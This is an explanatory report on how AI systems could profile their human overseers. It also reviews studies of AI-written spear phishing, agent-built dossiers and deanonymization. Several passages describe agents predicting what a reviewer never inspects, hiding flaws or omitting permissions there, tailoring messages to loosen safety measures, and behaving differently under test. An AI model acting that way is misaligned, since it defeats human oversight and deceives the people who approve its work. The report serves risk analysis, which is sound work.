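# Risks of AI systems building predictive profiles of their overseers

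## What an overseer profile is and what it could be used for

An overseer of an AI system is a person who rates its outputs, tests it, approves its actions or can stop it. An overseer profile is information about one overseer that makes that person's decisions predictable. It may be a written file, but a model with three years of someone's code reviews in its context may also predict the next review without describing the reviewer. An AI system with such a profile could fit its behaviour to what the overseer will notice and accept, which would make the overseer's approval weak evidence that the work is sound.

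Laws and company safety policies rely heavily on human overseers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of the job, which is to monitor a system and intervene when its behaviour creates risk. Intervening can mean correcting one output, halting a process or retraining the model, and an organisation may divide the work among operators, subject experts, developers and compliance officers.

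Four roles cover most cases of oversight. A rater compares two chatbot answers and picks the better one, and the developer trains the model on thousands of such choices. A safety tester tries, before release, to get the model to help with a cyberattack, and reports whether it did. A code reviewer accepts or rejects a change proposed by a coding agent (an AI system that writes and edits software over many steps). A manager can switch off a customer-service system after a run of complaints. Gaube and colleagues reserve the word oversight for people an organisation has deliberately assigned to it. In practice, more people oversee AI systems, because agents now ask their ordinary users for permission as they work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) treats those users as overseers too.

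### Identification, prediction and steering

Suppose a coding agent at a software company proposes a change to the payment system, and one reviewer must approve it before it takes effect. A profile of her could serve three purposes.

Identification means working out which person is overseeing the AI system. The overseer's account name on the review page may be enough to identify her. But if she joined the company last week and has left no trace online, knowing her name doesn't help the system predict what she will do.

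Prediction means estimating what an overseer will notice, believe or decide. For example, a code reviewer's past reviews might show that she reads tests line by line and skims configuration files. They might also show that she rejects every payment change that lacks a second reviewer. The agent could then predict her decision perfectly, but no wording would change it.

Steering means changing her decision by what the agent says or shows to her, for instance with a description that leads her to approve a change she would otherwise have sent back. Steering does not strictly need the other two, because a description that persuades most reviewers may also persuade one the agent has never identified. Mitchell and colleagues cite research finding that experienced developers who oversee coding agents tend to treat the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and to assume that code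 is correct if it passes its unit tests (small automatic checks of single functions). An agent that relied on those two habits would predict many reviewers fairly well without knowing anything about them individually.

Predicting an overseer's behavior can also do damage when the agent makes no attempt to influence her. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent that can predict what an overseer is unlikely to inspect can choose its plans or timing so that a problem escapes detection. For example, if the flaw is in a configuration file that the reviewer never opens, the agent doesn't need to persuade her of anything. This risk would therefore remain even if research showed that personal messages are hardly more persuasive than impersonal ones.

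### Where the information can come from

Some of the information in an overseer profile may already be in the model. Developers train language models on large amounts of public text, which can include an overseer's blog posts, conference talks and comments on open-source projects. This makes people who publish a lot easier to predict. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mentions some evidence that language models learn to infer the hidden states of the people who wrote their training text, and adds that other researchers contest this evidence.

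Web search can give a model information about a person that it did not learn in training. The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes* describes a test by Lermen and colleagues on partly redacted interviews with scientists. A language model first used each transcript to write a structured profile, with entries such as field of study, education and tools. An agent then searched the web for a person who matched. It correctly identified at least 9 of the 33 people in the analysis, although the interviews had been redacted to hide their identities.

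Workplace mail and files are a richer source, and an office agent often needs access to them to be useful. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) considers organisations that install an AI agent by default on the devices they manage and can use its standing instructions to give it a second task, such as performance review. The paper is about employers monitoring their staff, but the same access would let the agent read a reviewer's or manager's correspondence if they work on the same systems.

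A system can also build a profile from memory of earlier conversations. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) describes chatbots that maintain a running estimate of the user's internal state, inferred from the dialogue so far. One component, the transition model $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, gives the probability that the user is in state $s_t$ now, given their previous state and the system's last action. Another, $p(o_t \mid s_t)$, links that state to what the user writes. The aim is better personalised conversation, an ordinary commercial goal. But the transition model forecasts how a person will react to what the system does, and the design also uses it to choose the next action, which gives the system a means of steering the user.

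The last source is what the overseer writes during the work. A reviewer who asks about error handling three times in one afternoon reveals what she checks, even if the agent doesn't know her name. A company can switch off the agent's memory or withhold the staff directory, but it cannot easily hide a reviewer's comments from the agent that has to act on them.

### Why no hostile intent is needed

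Nobody has to build a system to exploit its overseers for this to happen. Carroll and colleagues separate the incentive to influence people from the intent to do so. An incentive exists if a behaviour raises the reward a system receives in training. They make this precise with causal influence diagrams, which draw arrows between a system's decisions, the relevant features of the world and the quantity that training maximises. If a path from the system's actions to its reward runs through some feature, the system has an incentive to control that feature. In the payment example one path runs from the agent's description of its change to the reviewer's belief about the change, then to her approval, then to reward. Her belief lies on the path. (So does the quality of the code, by another route, which is the one the company wants.)

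An incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, because the system may be too weak or trained too briefly to find it. Carroll and colleagues speak of intent only when a system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective, and they make no claim about its inner life.

The most common form of such training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer adjusts a model so that human raters approve of its answers more often. Carroll and colleagues conclude that, without further constraints, the resulting systems likely have an incentive to win approval by any available means. One possible example is using an authoritative tone that leads raters to accept wrong answers. Another is sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what its listener wants to hear. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026)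 also traces sycophancy to training that rewarded agreement. Mitchell and colleagues describe how the effect could reinforce itself. A tired reviewer approves a fluent explanation quickly, the developer counts the approval as a success, and further training favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.

Training on pooled scores teaches a model what pleases the average rater, but a profile of one person requires repeated feedback from that person. The system could get this through stored memory, a long working session or retraining on one team's approvals. Trial and error could then be enough to fit its behaviour to that person, without anyone, including the system, planning a deception. For example, if the reviewer sends back descriptions that list open questions and approves those that list passed tests, an agent rewarded for approval may stop listing open questions.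 Whether current models adapt to particular judges in this way is an empirical question.

Most adaptation to users is harmless, and people pay for it. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), which presents a method for auditing AI agents, found in a case study that agents responded measurably to salient information about their user, and likened them more to personalised social media than to traditional search engines. A coding agent, for example, should pick up a team's naming conventions. Carroll and colleagues give the example of software that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn faster. It would be useless if it did not influence pupils, and a pupil can ask for that influence. They call influence persuasion when the person is aware of it and meaningfully assents to it, and coercion when the person is aware but does not assent. Manipulation, on their account, probably requires that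 the person be unaware to some degree.

This suggests testing the rule an agent follows by asking whether the reviewer would object if she saw it. She would not object to "Keep summaries short, because she asked for that," but she would object to "Leave out the new network permission, because she never asks about permissions." Many cases are less clear. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a classification of risks by researchers at Amazon, includes a category called leadership manipulation, in which a model tailors its communications to key decision-makers so that they loosen safety measures or grant it wider permissions. One warning sign it lists is a persuasion strategy that varies with the user's apparent role or authority. This is weak evidence on its own, since any good adviser explains things differently to an executive and to an engineer.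 Giving the two of them different facts, another sign on the list, is much harder to excuse.

### Terms from research on deception

Much of the evidence on what personal information adds comes from computer security. Social engineering means getting a person to do something by deceiving or pressuring them. The *social engineering* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) centres on tricking people into giving up information or access, which is too narrow to cover winning approval for a bad code change. Phishing is the best-known form of social engineering. NIST's *phishing* entry describes fraudulent emails or websites in which the attacker poses as a legitimate business or a reputable person. In generic phishing, the attacker sends the same message to many people. In spear phishing, the attacker writes for one recipient and uses personal information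 to make the message more plausible, as IEEE's *Social Engineering (security)* explains. The pretext is the invented story that makes the request look legitimate, such as an audit or a call from technical support. Tailoring means fitting a message, honest or not, to facts about its recipient.

Researchers and companies usually score test phishing messages by click rate. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) defines click rate as the number of people who clicked a suspicious link or attachment divided by the number who received the message.

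### What a profile is worth

The value of an overseer profile is the success rate with the profile minus the success rate of the best message written without it:

$$V = p_{\text{profile}} - p_{\text{best generic}}$$

Success can mean a click, an approval or a changed opinion, as long as it means the same thing on both sides. $V$ can be negative, for example if a personal detail makes the recipient suspicious.

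A phishing email can be very hard to recognise even if it contains no facts about any individual. The Phish Scale rates this difficulty, partly from visible warning signs such as spelling errors and partly from how well the story fits the recipients' work. To score the fit, an assessor gives up to 8 points each for resemblance to a workplace process, relevance to the job, match with current events and worry about the consequences of not clicking, then subtracts up to 8 for relevant training. A hypothetical warning about an unpaid invoice, sent to a whole finance department with no personal details, might score 8 + 8 + 2 + 4 − 4 = 18, just enough for a "strong" fit. With 14 warning signs or fewer, it would rate as "very difficult" to detect. Dawkins and Jacobs remark that a strong fit comes close to what people often call spear phishing.

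The baseline should therefore include knowledge of a person's role. Suppose a message built on a personal profile succeeds with 30% of recipients, a crude lottery scam with 5%, and the invoice message with 24%. The profile seems to add 25 percentage points when compared with the scam, but it adds only 6 when compared with the invoice message, which is the best generic one. A fair test should also send tailored and generic messages to the same kind of people, and preferably both should be written with equal care.

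Whether a report gives ratios or percentage points also affects which result looks more alarming. In a hypothetical example, a profile raises the success rate from 2% to 6% in one setting and from 40% to 60% in another. Success triples in the first setting and rises by half in the second, so reporting ratios would make the first result look more alarming. But the first increase is only 4 percentage points, or 40 extra successes among 1,000 people, while the second is 20 points, or 200 extra successes.

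An agent may put hundreds of changes before the same reviewer, which complicates this comparison. If attempts were independent, 50 tries at 2% would give a 64% chance of at least one success, and 50 tries at 6% would give 95%, so the gap would grow from 4 points to about 32. At the higher rates, the gap would shrink from 20 points on one try to about 7 after five, because even the generic message nearly always gets through eventually. Real attempts are not independent, since a reviewer who catches one trick will probably look harder at the next change. Still, a difference measured on single messages may not predict the difference over a long working relationship.

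### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Phishing experiments have the advantage of recording what people do when they do not expect a test. But a click takes a second and involves less deliberation than approving a payment change, and NIST warns that click rates can create a false sense of security when the reader ignores how hard the message was to recognize as phishing. Profiling and prediction studies are relevant to the first two uses of a profile, identification and prediction, but not to steering. Persuasion trials that randomly assign people to tailored or untailored messages come closest to measuring $V$, although a shift in stated opinion is not a decision with consequences for the person who makes it. Case reports prove that an approach can work on a real gatekeeper under real conditions. They give no success rate, because failed attempts mostly go unreported, and they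 rarely show whether a generic approach would have worked as well.

Tests on AI models are the only direct evidence on whether a model will use a profile unprompted, but their results are hard to interpret. Kumarage and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated scenarios cannot distinguish deliberate strategy from a learned statistical association. They found risky behaviour in 70.5% of scenarios with one model, GLM-4.7, and in 14.5% with its successor, but could not tell whether the newer model was safer or better at recognising a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models can produce different outputs under evaluation and in deployment, and *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) reports that output also varies with whether the observer is a human or another AI. A low rate of profile use in laboratory tests could therefore understate the same model's rate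 in deployment.

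## Phishing experiments on what personal details add

In April 2005, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues at Indiana University ran the first experiment to measure how often an individual phishing attack succeeds (*Social Phishing*, 2005). They collected public data from social network sites on who was friends with whom, and matched it against the university's address book. They then sent students aged 18 to 24 an email that appeared to come from a friend. The email linked to a website outside the university's domain that asked for the student's university username and password. The researchers checked each password against the university's login system without keeping it, and counted an attack as successful only if the password worked, which is a stricter measure than counting clicks.

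A control group received the same message from an invented person with a university email address, and 15 of 94 students (16%) gave away their password. When the message appeared to come from a friend, 349 of 487 students (72%) did. The gap of 56 percentage points is far too large to be chance, and because the messages were otherwise the same, it comes from a single personal fact, the name of a friend.

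Jagatic and colleagues used the friend's name to pose as the friend, so their result is weaker evidence about a sender who cannot impersonate anyone and can only mention facts about the recipient. Their sample also limits the result, because they chose students who had published a lot of information about themselves, to represent typical phishing victims rather than typical students. Few people at the time understood how easily anyone can fake a sender's address, and in comments after the experiment, many participants were convinced that the researchers had broken into their email accounts.

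A message may not need a friend's name to do this well. Jagatic and colleagues mention a test at the West Point military academy, in which 80% of 400 cadets followed a link about their grade report in an email from a fictitious colonel. Following a link is easier than typing in a password, so the 80% can't be compared directly with the 72%. But a grade report is a plausible subject for any cadet, and the sender would not have needed to research individual cadets. A better generic message might therefore have had a much higher success rate than the 16% in the Indiana control group, and the friend's name would then have added well under 56 points.

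### A field trial with 7,741 university staff

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested tailored phishing on a much larger scale in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference. Their trial covered 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, including researchers, administrators and technical staff. Language models wrote the tailored emails.

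The researchers first searched the web for each employee's email address. They found public information on 4,010 people and none on the other 3,731. They had no details for tailoring emails to the second group, so they randomly assigned each person in it one of two generic emails. One was a password-reset notice modelled on the university's earlier phishing training. The other was an invitation to a staff survey, which the researchers chose from three drafts by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

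The researchers randomly picked 100 of the 4,010 people with public information to receive emails tailored by a human expert. They sorted the remaining 3,910 into three groups of about equal size by the length of the profile a language model had written of each person. They then randomly picked 200 people from each group as controls, who received one of the two generic emails. The other 3,310 each received an email tailored by a language model, typically a conference invitation, a request to collaborate or a seminar announcement.

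The paper's main result is a click rate of 10.0% for these tailored emails, against 3.9% for generic ones. The generic rate is low mainly because 3,106 of the 3,653 generic emails that arrived (85%) went to staff without public information, who could not have received a tailored email. These staff clicked on only 3.6% of the generic emails they received, while staff with public information clicked on 5.9% of theirs.

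Why people without public information clicked less is unclear. Some of their accounts may have been dormant, since 17% of the emails to them never arrived, compared with 9% of the generic emails to people with public information. Whatever the reason, a matched comparison has to leave them out. The detailed results allow this because the controls were chosen at random from the same groups as the people who received tailored emails. The table shows clicks as a share of delivered emails and combines the two generic emails.

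| Staff group | Generic email | Email tailored by a language model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public information | 112 of 3,106 (3.6%) | none sent | |
| Short profile | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 7.2 points |
| Medium profile | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 5.4 points |
| Long profile | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 0.9 points |
| All with public information | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 4.5 points |

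Among people with public information, tailoring raised the click rate from 5.9% to 10.4%. (The paper's 10.0% also counts emails that never arrived.) The ratio is about 1.8, whereas Czybik and colleagues report 2.74. Tailoring would produce about 45 extra clicks per 1,000 emails.

Tailoring almost certainly increased clicks in this trial, but the size of the increase is uncertain because the control groups are small and only 32 people in them clicked. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.25 to 2.5 for the ratio of click rates and about 2.3 to 6.8 percentage points for the difference.

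### What could make the true effect smaller or larger

The trial may have lacked a strong generic message. Among staff with public information, the rate was 6.8% for the survey invitation (18 of 264) and 4.9% for the password notice (14 of 283). Compared with the survey invitation alone, tailoring added only 3.6 percentage points. The password notice also resembled emails the staff had seen in earlier training. In 2024, one such training email had a click rate of 5.3% among academic staff, and another had a click rate of 7.0% among other employees. The second email used a human resources pretext, so it suited its readers' role without containing anything about them as individuals.

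The tailored emails also had different subjects from the generic ones. A conference invitation offers a researcher something attractive, which a password notice does not. Some recipients might have clicked on any well-written conference invitation, even one with no facts about them. To find out, the researchers would have had to send the same well-written invitation to a random sample of the academic staff. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the 4.5 points came from the choice of subject.

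Other features of the trial probably made the tailored emails less effective. Czybik and colleagues used small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on their own hardware. They did this partly to protect the employees' data and partly because a cautious attacker might avoid commercial services. In a small side trial with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models, but the researchers did not measure clicks. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of the models tested.

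One week before the first test email, every employee also got a warning about the coming phishing training, with learning material and an instruction to delete anything suspicious. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which people who received no warning clicked more often, and they conclude that their own click rates are a lower bound. This is reasonable for the rates, but the difference between tailored and generic emails isn't necessarily a lower bound. A warning may help people more against a familiar password scam than against a personal invitation, and in that case it would have widened the difference.

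### Longer profiles and fewer clicks

Staff with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3% of the tailored emails, about half the rate of the other two groups. They clicked on 5.5% of the generic emails, so tailoring added less than 1 percentage point, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Czybik and colleagues attribute this to how the language models used the information. When a model had only a few facts about someone, it tended to repeat them almost word for word, which kept the email short and concrete. When it had many, it paraphrased them, left some out and strayed from the person's actual interests. As evidence, the researchers compared the wording of the profiles and the emails. In 70% of the emails to people with long profiles, the most frequent words hardly overlapped with those in the profile, compared with 65% for short profiles and 62% for medium ones.

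These differences in wording seem too small to explain a click rate that fell by half. Another measure in the paper, the share of profile words reused in the email, had a median of 17% for long profiles and 18% for the others. A longer profile would lower this share almost automatically, since a short email can reuse only so many words. The trial does not establish the explanation, though it is plausible.

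There are at least two other possible explanations. Academics with a large public presence may get so many unsolicited invitations that they ignore most of them. This would make them hard to reach with a tailored invitation but no more suspicious of a password notice than their colleagues, which matches the pattern in the table. Alternatively, the long profiles may have contained more mistakes. The researchers noticed that the models sometimes mixed up people with similar names, and a profile that blends two people will probably be longer than a profile of one. Under any of these explanations, collecting more text about a person did not make them easier to deceive.

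### The same information in the hands of a skilled writer

The 100 emails written by a human expert did much better. Of the 99 that arrived, 24 led to a click (24.2%). The expert, a senior researcher with phishing experience, had access to the same public information as the language models and used the same invented senders. The expert spent five minutes researching each recipient and two minutes writing the email.

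This rate is 14 points higher than the language models' and 18 points higher than that of the generic emails in the matched comparison. With only 99 recipients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the language models' 10.4%. The small models evidently failed to use much of the useful public information.

That information may not account for all 18 points, because the comparison also reflects the writer's skill. The expert wrote every tailored email from scratch, whereas the human-written generic email was an old training template. If the expert had spent an afternoon writing one excellent generic email, the gap might have been much smaller.

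Czybik and colleagues treat the expert's result as an upper bound on what better models could achieve, but a stronger model might exceed it because the expert had only two minutes to write each email. A stronger model would also be much cheaper than the expert. The language models needed about 45 seconds and 3 cents for each email, while the expert took almost 12 hours to write 100.

### A small trial with much higher click rates

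In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) found that more than half of their participants clicked on tailored emails. They recruited 101 people on and around university campuses by offering a $5 gift card, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work when they signed up. A journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, was published in 2026.

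An AI agent then searched the web for some of the participants and wrote a profile of each. The researchers judged 88% of the profiles to be accurate and sufficient. Another 8% described the right person but contained little useful information, and 4% described someone else. The search was easier because the agent had each person's affiliation and field as well as their name.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups of about 25. In the control group, 12% clicked. The click rate was 54% for emails the AI system wrote from the profiles, 56% when a human could also correct the profile or the text, and 54% for an email written by human experts.

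The 42-point gap between the control group and the AI emails does not isolate the effect of a profile, because the emails also differed in other ways. The control email was ordinary spam offering a place at a research workshop in return for payment, which the researchers had toned down until common email services let it through. The AI emails had better writing, a more attractive offer and deliberate persuasion techniques as well as personal facts. Any of these could have raised the click rate.

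The human experts' email is a better baseline, because everyone in that group received the same text, with at most their name added. It was written as if from a researcher at a well-known university and invited students from all fields to apply as research assistants before a deadline. Heiding and colleagues call it semi-personalised because it suited students and researchers, but it is close to generic phishing. It did exactly as well as emails built on individual profiles.

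Taken at face value, this result means the profile added nothing. But the groups were so small that a 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −28 to +27 percentage points. A formatting error also made the link cover several lines of text instead of a few words in 11 of the 24 experts' emails. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 (38%) who received the email as intended. This difference may be due to chance, but if the larger link did attract clicks, the generic email would have done worse than the tailored ones without the error, which would suggest that the profiles were useful.

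Among participants who gave an explanation, about 40% in the AI groups and about 20% in the human experts' group said that the personal content had made them trust the email. Everyone in the human experts' group had received the same text, so people can evidently experience a message as personal when it merely suits their situation.

Heiding and colleagues expect that a single email would work less well with a more varied audience. A student looking for a research position and an accountant at the same university are unlikely to respond to the same offer. This suggests that individual profiles are most valuable when no single story suits everyone.

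### Other recent tests

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) used a similar control and has the same problem. Language models wrote about 18,000 emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 users, and the researchers compared these with some 4,000 real phishing messages from an industry archive. Human raters found the AI emails less suspicious and scored them higher on all eight of the study's measures. Ordinary mass phishing is often crude, so this result may have more to do with good writing than with the Instagram posts. The researchers did not send the emails to the account owners, so the study has no click rates.

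Several large field trials tested AI-written phishing without tailoring it to individuals. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reports experiments on about 9,000 university employees, using emails that exploited trust between colleagues. Emails written by language models worked as well as those written by the organisation's communications professionals, and in some cases better. These results are useful for judging how well the models write, but they do not measure what personal information adds.

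Czybik and colleagues reviewed nine earlier studies of AI-written phishing and found none that had sent individually tailored emails to a large number of people. The evidence on what personal details add therefore depends heavily on their own matched comparison, which comes from a single university with unusually well-prepared staff.

### Adding workplace details one level at a time

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) varied how much information they gave a language model about each recipient. They recruited 180 working adults in the United States through an online panel. Each participant supplied their name, employer, job title and responsibilities, along with a coworker's first name and a project the two shared. GPT-4o then wrote eight phishing emails for each participant, two at each of four levels of detail.

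The participants knew that the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100, and chose whether they would open the link, investigate further, delete the email or report it. They gave 1,436 usable ratings.

| Information available to the model | Average convincingness | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Level 2: also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
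| Level 3: also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Level 4: also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

On average, each additional level raised convincingness by 2.40 points and the odds of choosing to open the link by 28%. Odds are the number of people who would open the link divided by the number who would not, so a 28% rise in odds raises the share who would open it by much less than 28 percentage points. From the first level to the fourth, that share rose by 11 percentage points.

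Participants were no more willing to click at level 3 than at level 2, and only level 4 differed clearly from level 1. Most of the level 4 emails came from an invented person who mentioned the participant's real coworker. Participants would have opened the link in 47.3% of these emails, compared with 31.0% of the emails that seemed to come from a department. Francia and colleagues caution that the coworker's name may not be the cause, because the model chose the senders and the same emails could mention a shared project. Still, the result is consistent with the Indiana experiment, where the only difference was a familiar name.

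This design avoids some weaknesses of the field trials. The same model wrote every email, the same people judged all four levels, and even the least personal emails named the recipient's employer. But the model invented a new pretext for each email, so some of the variation comes from better or worse pretexts.

Personal detail also changed what people would do with the emails they did not fall for. Among answers other than opening the link, reporting the email fell from 37% at level 1 to 28% at level 4, while deleting it rose from 14% to 20%. If employees behave this way at work, a tailored email that failed would be less likely to alert anyone else. Francia and colleagues leave that question to future research.

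### Stated and observed clicking

Survey answers are a poor guide to how often people click in real life. Participants in the survey by Francia and colleagues said they would open the link in 36.9% of cases, even though they knew that every email was phishing. Staff in Braunschweig, who had only a general warning, clicked on 10.4% of the emails that language models had tailored to them. The two groups differ in many ways, but the survey's format probably inflated its figure. Participants had to choose one of four actions and had no option to ignore the email, which busy people often do. They also risked nothing by choosing to click.

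People can err in the other direction when they describe their past behaviour. After the Indiana experiment, participants left hundreds of comments on the project's website, and nobody admitted to falling for the email. Jagatic and colleagues suspect that surveys therefore severely underestimate how often phishing succeeds.

The 11-point rise between level 1 and level 4 therefore shouldn't be added to a real click rate. The ranking of the four levels is more reliable than the size of the differences between them, because each participant judged all four under the same conditions.

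### Why fit matters more than the number of details

Francia and colleagues also asked participants what made their highest-rated and lowest-rated emails more or less convincing. Participants mentioned personal relevance 329 times, 220 times as making the email more convincing and 109 times as making it less convincing. The negative comments were mostly about details that were wrong or vague. One participant received a request to collect lesson plans, but did not use lesson plans at work. Another received an email mentioning an events team that their employer did not have.

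Participants could also find an email suspicious even when its facts were correct. They commented 62 times on the channel used to contact them, and 58 of those comments were negative. Some would have expected the same request by phone or on Microsoft Teams, so an email about it looked odd. They were also suspicious of requests that did not match their employer's normal procedures, such as an email asking them to update an account that staff never update themselves.

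A wrong detail can be worse than no detail. A generic email makes no claims about the recipient, so the recipient has less to check it against. Suppose that a correct detail raises the chance of success by 4 points and a wrong one lowers it by 8. Adding the detail then helps only if the probability $q$ that it is correct satisfies

$$4q > 8(1-q),$$

which means that $q$ must be above two thirds. Mistakes also accumulate. If each detail has a 90% chance of being correct, an email with one detail is free of errors 90% of the time, but an email with five is free of errors only 59% of the time. The numbers are invented, but they show how a longer profile could produce a less convincing message.

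A programming error in the Indiana experiment led to a result that suggests the same thing. The researchers had planned a third test, in which a friend seemed to forward a message from a whole group of friends. Because of the error, the students received a message that was addressed to someone else and named them as its original author. The success rate was 53%, compared with 72% for the simple message from a friend. The students in the two tests were not strictly comparable, but some who received the garbled message took it for an email virus.

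A few well-chosen facts about a person may be enough for a phishing email. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues found that their AI-written emails typically used only one or two true details about the person, such as a hobby or a recent trip. Each email contained between 17 and 50 other names and places, most of which the models invented. The researchers also found that a person's first few posts contained most of the useful information, and that posts after about the tenth added little.

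More information can still help a writer who knows how to select from it. Francia and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, SpearSim, in which people wrote phishing messages with either a little or a lot of information about their targets. Those with more information deceived more people and wrote more meaningful stories. The human expert in Braunschweig also made far better use of the public information than the small language models did. Models better at judging which facts suit a situation could therefore gain more from a long profile than the models in these trials did.

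The mistakes in the survey also indicate that, although GPT-4o had the participants' names, jobs and projects, it lacked information about how their workplaces normally handled a request and which channel people would use for it. An organisation's public web pages rarely explain such routines, but its internal messages contain many examples of them.

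## How much can be learned about a named person and how well it predicts their choices

The effort required has been most people's main protection against a private investigation. A skilled person needed days to compile a detailed profile, and hardly anyone would have spent that long on an ordinary code reviewer. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent to test how much of this protection is left. The agent starts with a person's name and enough information to distinguish them from others with the same name. It then searches sources that anyone can query online, including some commercial databases, and writes a dossier.

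### What an agent can find out about a named person

In *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, Antipov (2026) reports that about 140 volunteers let an AI agent investigate them. The average dossier contained about 12,800 words and 12 photos and cost about $100 to produce. Of the volunteers, 89 read their dossier in full and filled in a questionnaire. They rated its accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. Their median guess was that a human would have needed 30 hours for the same work, but few people know how long such an investigation takes.

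A comparison with professionals gives better evidence on cost. Paleka and colleagues hired three private investigators at an average of $72 an hour, and gave them and the agent the same 88 questions about seven of the volunteers, on matters such as family, relationships and where the person lived. The investigators spent about four hours and $284 on each investigation and answered 55% of the questions correctly. The agent matched their accuracy for $16, about one eighteenth of the cost. With an average budget of $70, it answered 78% correctly. It also found answers to 15 questions that none of the investigators had solved. Guessing has a success rate close to zero on questions such as a person's home address.

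The agent had one advantage in the comparison, because the investigators had to work online, without their normal witness interviews and site visits. They could still use their usual paid databases and AI tools. Seven people are too few to show how well the agent would do on people in general.

According to Antipov, 97% of the volunteers found at least one mistake in their dossiers, but a detailed check of 20 dossiers found that only about 3% of the claims were false, with another 2% that nobody could settle. These figures are consistent because a dossier with 100 claims, each with a 3% chance of being false, would have a $1 - 0.97^{100}$, or about 95%, chance of containing at least one false claim. Some mistakes were harmless, as when the agent mistook a family cat's Facebook page for the profile of a volunteer's sister, but the agent also wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their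 achievements. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026) reports that 13% of the false statements assessed could have caused serious harm.

An error rate of 3% is low for someone tailoring a message. In the earlier invented phishing example, adding a detail was worthwhile as long as its chance of being wrong was below one third.

Planting false information didn't help much in the one case where the researchers tried it, though this is only anecdotal evidence. 爱范儿 describes a volunteer who changed his birth year and home town on social media and thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper. The agent noted in its dossier on him that he seemed to be deliberately covering his tracks. The girlfriend only made it use 5% more of its budget on checking.

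The facts in these dossiers are intrusive, but few concern how a person works. A reviewer's home address does not help an agent predict whether she will approve a change to the payment system. Evidence of an affair doesn't either, although someone could use it to blackmail her into approving one, which would require very little insight into how she normally decides.

### Identifying the person behind a text

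Some overseers are anonymous to the system they oversee. A rater may appear only as a number, or a tester may use a shared account. To build a dossier on such a person, an agent would first have to work out who they are.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether AI could identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to name the person. It named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and declined to give a name for the rest. A name picked at random from the web would almost never be right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

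These users had made no effort to hide, and Lermen and colleagues warn that they are much easier to identify than most people who write under a pseudonym. The redacted interviews with scientists are a more realistic test because someone had tried to protect the scientists' identities. The agent identified 9 of 33, but the researchers had chosen those 33 from 125 transcripts because the scientists in them discussed their past research. The 9 are about 7% of all 125.

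People who reveal more about themselves are much easier to identify. In a separate test without web search, Lermen and colleagues matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, tuning their method so that 99% of the matches it proposed were correct. It found 45.1% of the true matches, while an older method without language models found 0.1%. When they linked Reddit users' accounts across different film communities with the same accuracy requirement, the new method found 2.8% of the true matches and the older one found none.

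Identifying who wrote an unsigned comment is much easier for an agent inside a company than for one searching the whole web, because there are fewer candidates. If a team has 12 reviewers, a random guess is right 8% of the time, and the agent could compare the comment with signed ones from earlier reviews. But many review comments are only a few words long, which leaves little to compare.

Even an anonymous text contains information about its author. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) estimated the ages of 300 authors of synthetic online comments, using a small sample of the numbers that a Qwen model keeps in memory as it reads. The estimate was within five years for 47.7% of the authors, compared with 24.0% for guessing the median age every time. The model's internal record of a text therefore contains information about the writer's age, whether or not the model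 uses it. Synthetic comments may contain more obvious clues than real ones.

Developers can train chatbots to refuse this kind of work, but they do so unevenly. In *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), an audit with 30 consenting computer scientists, Doubao 1.5 Pro refused 70% of the requests and DeepSeek V3 refused none.

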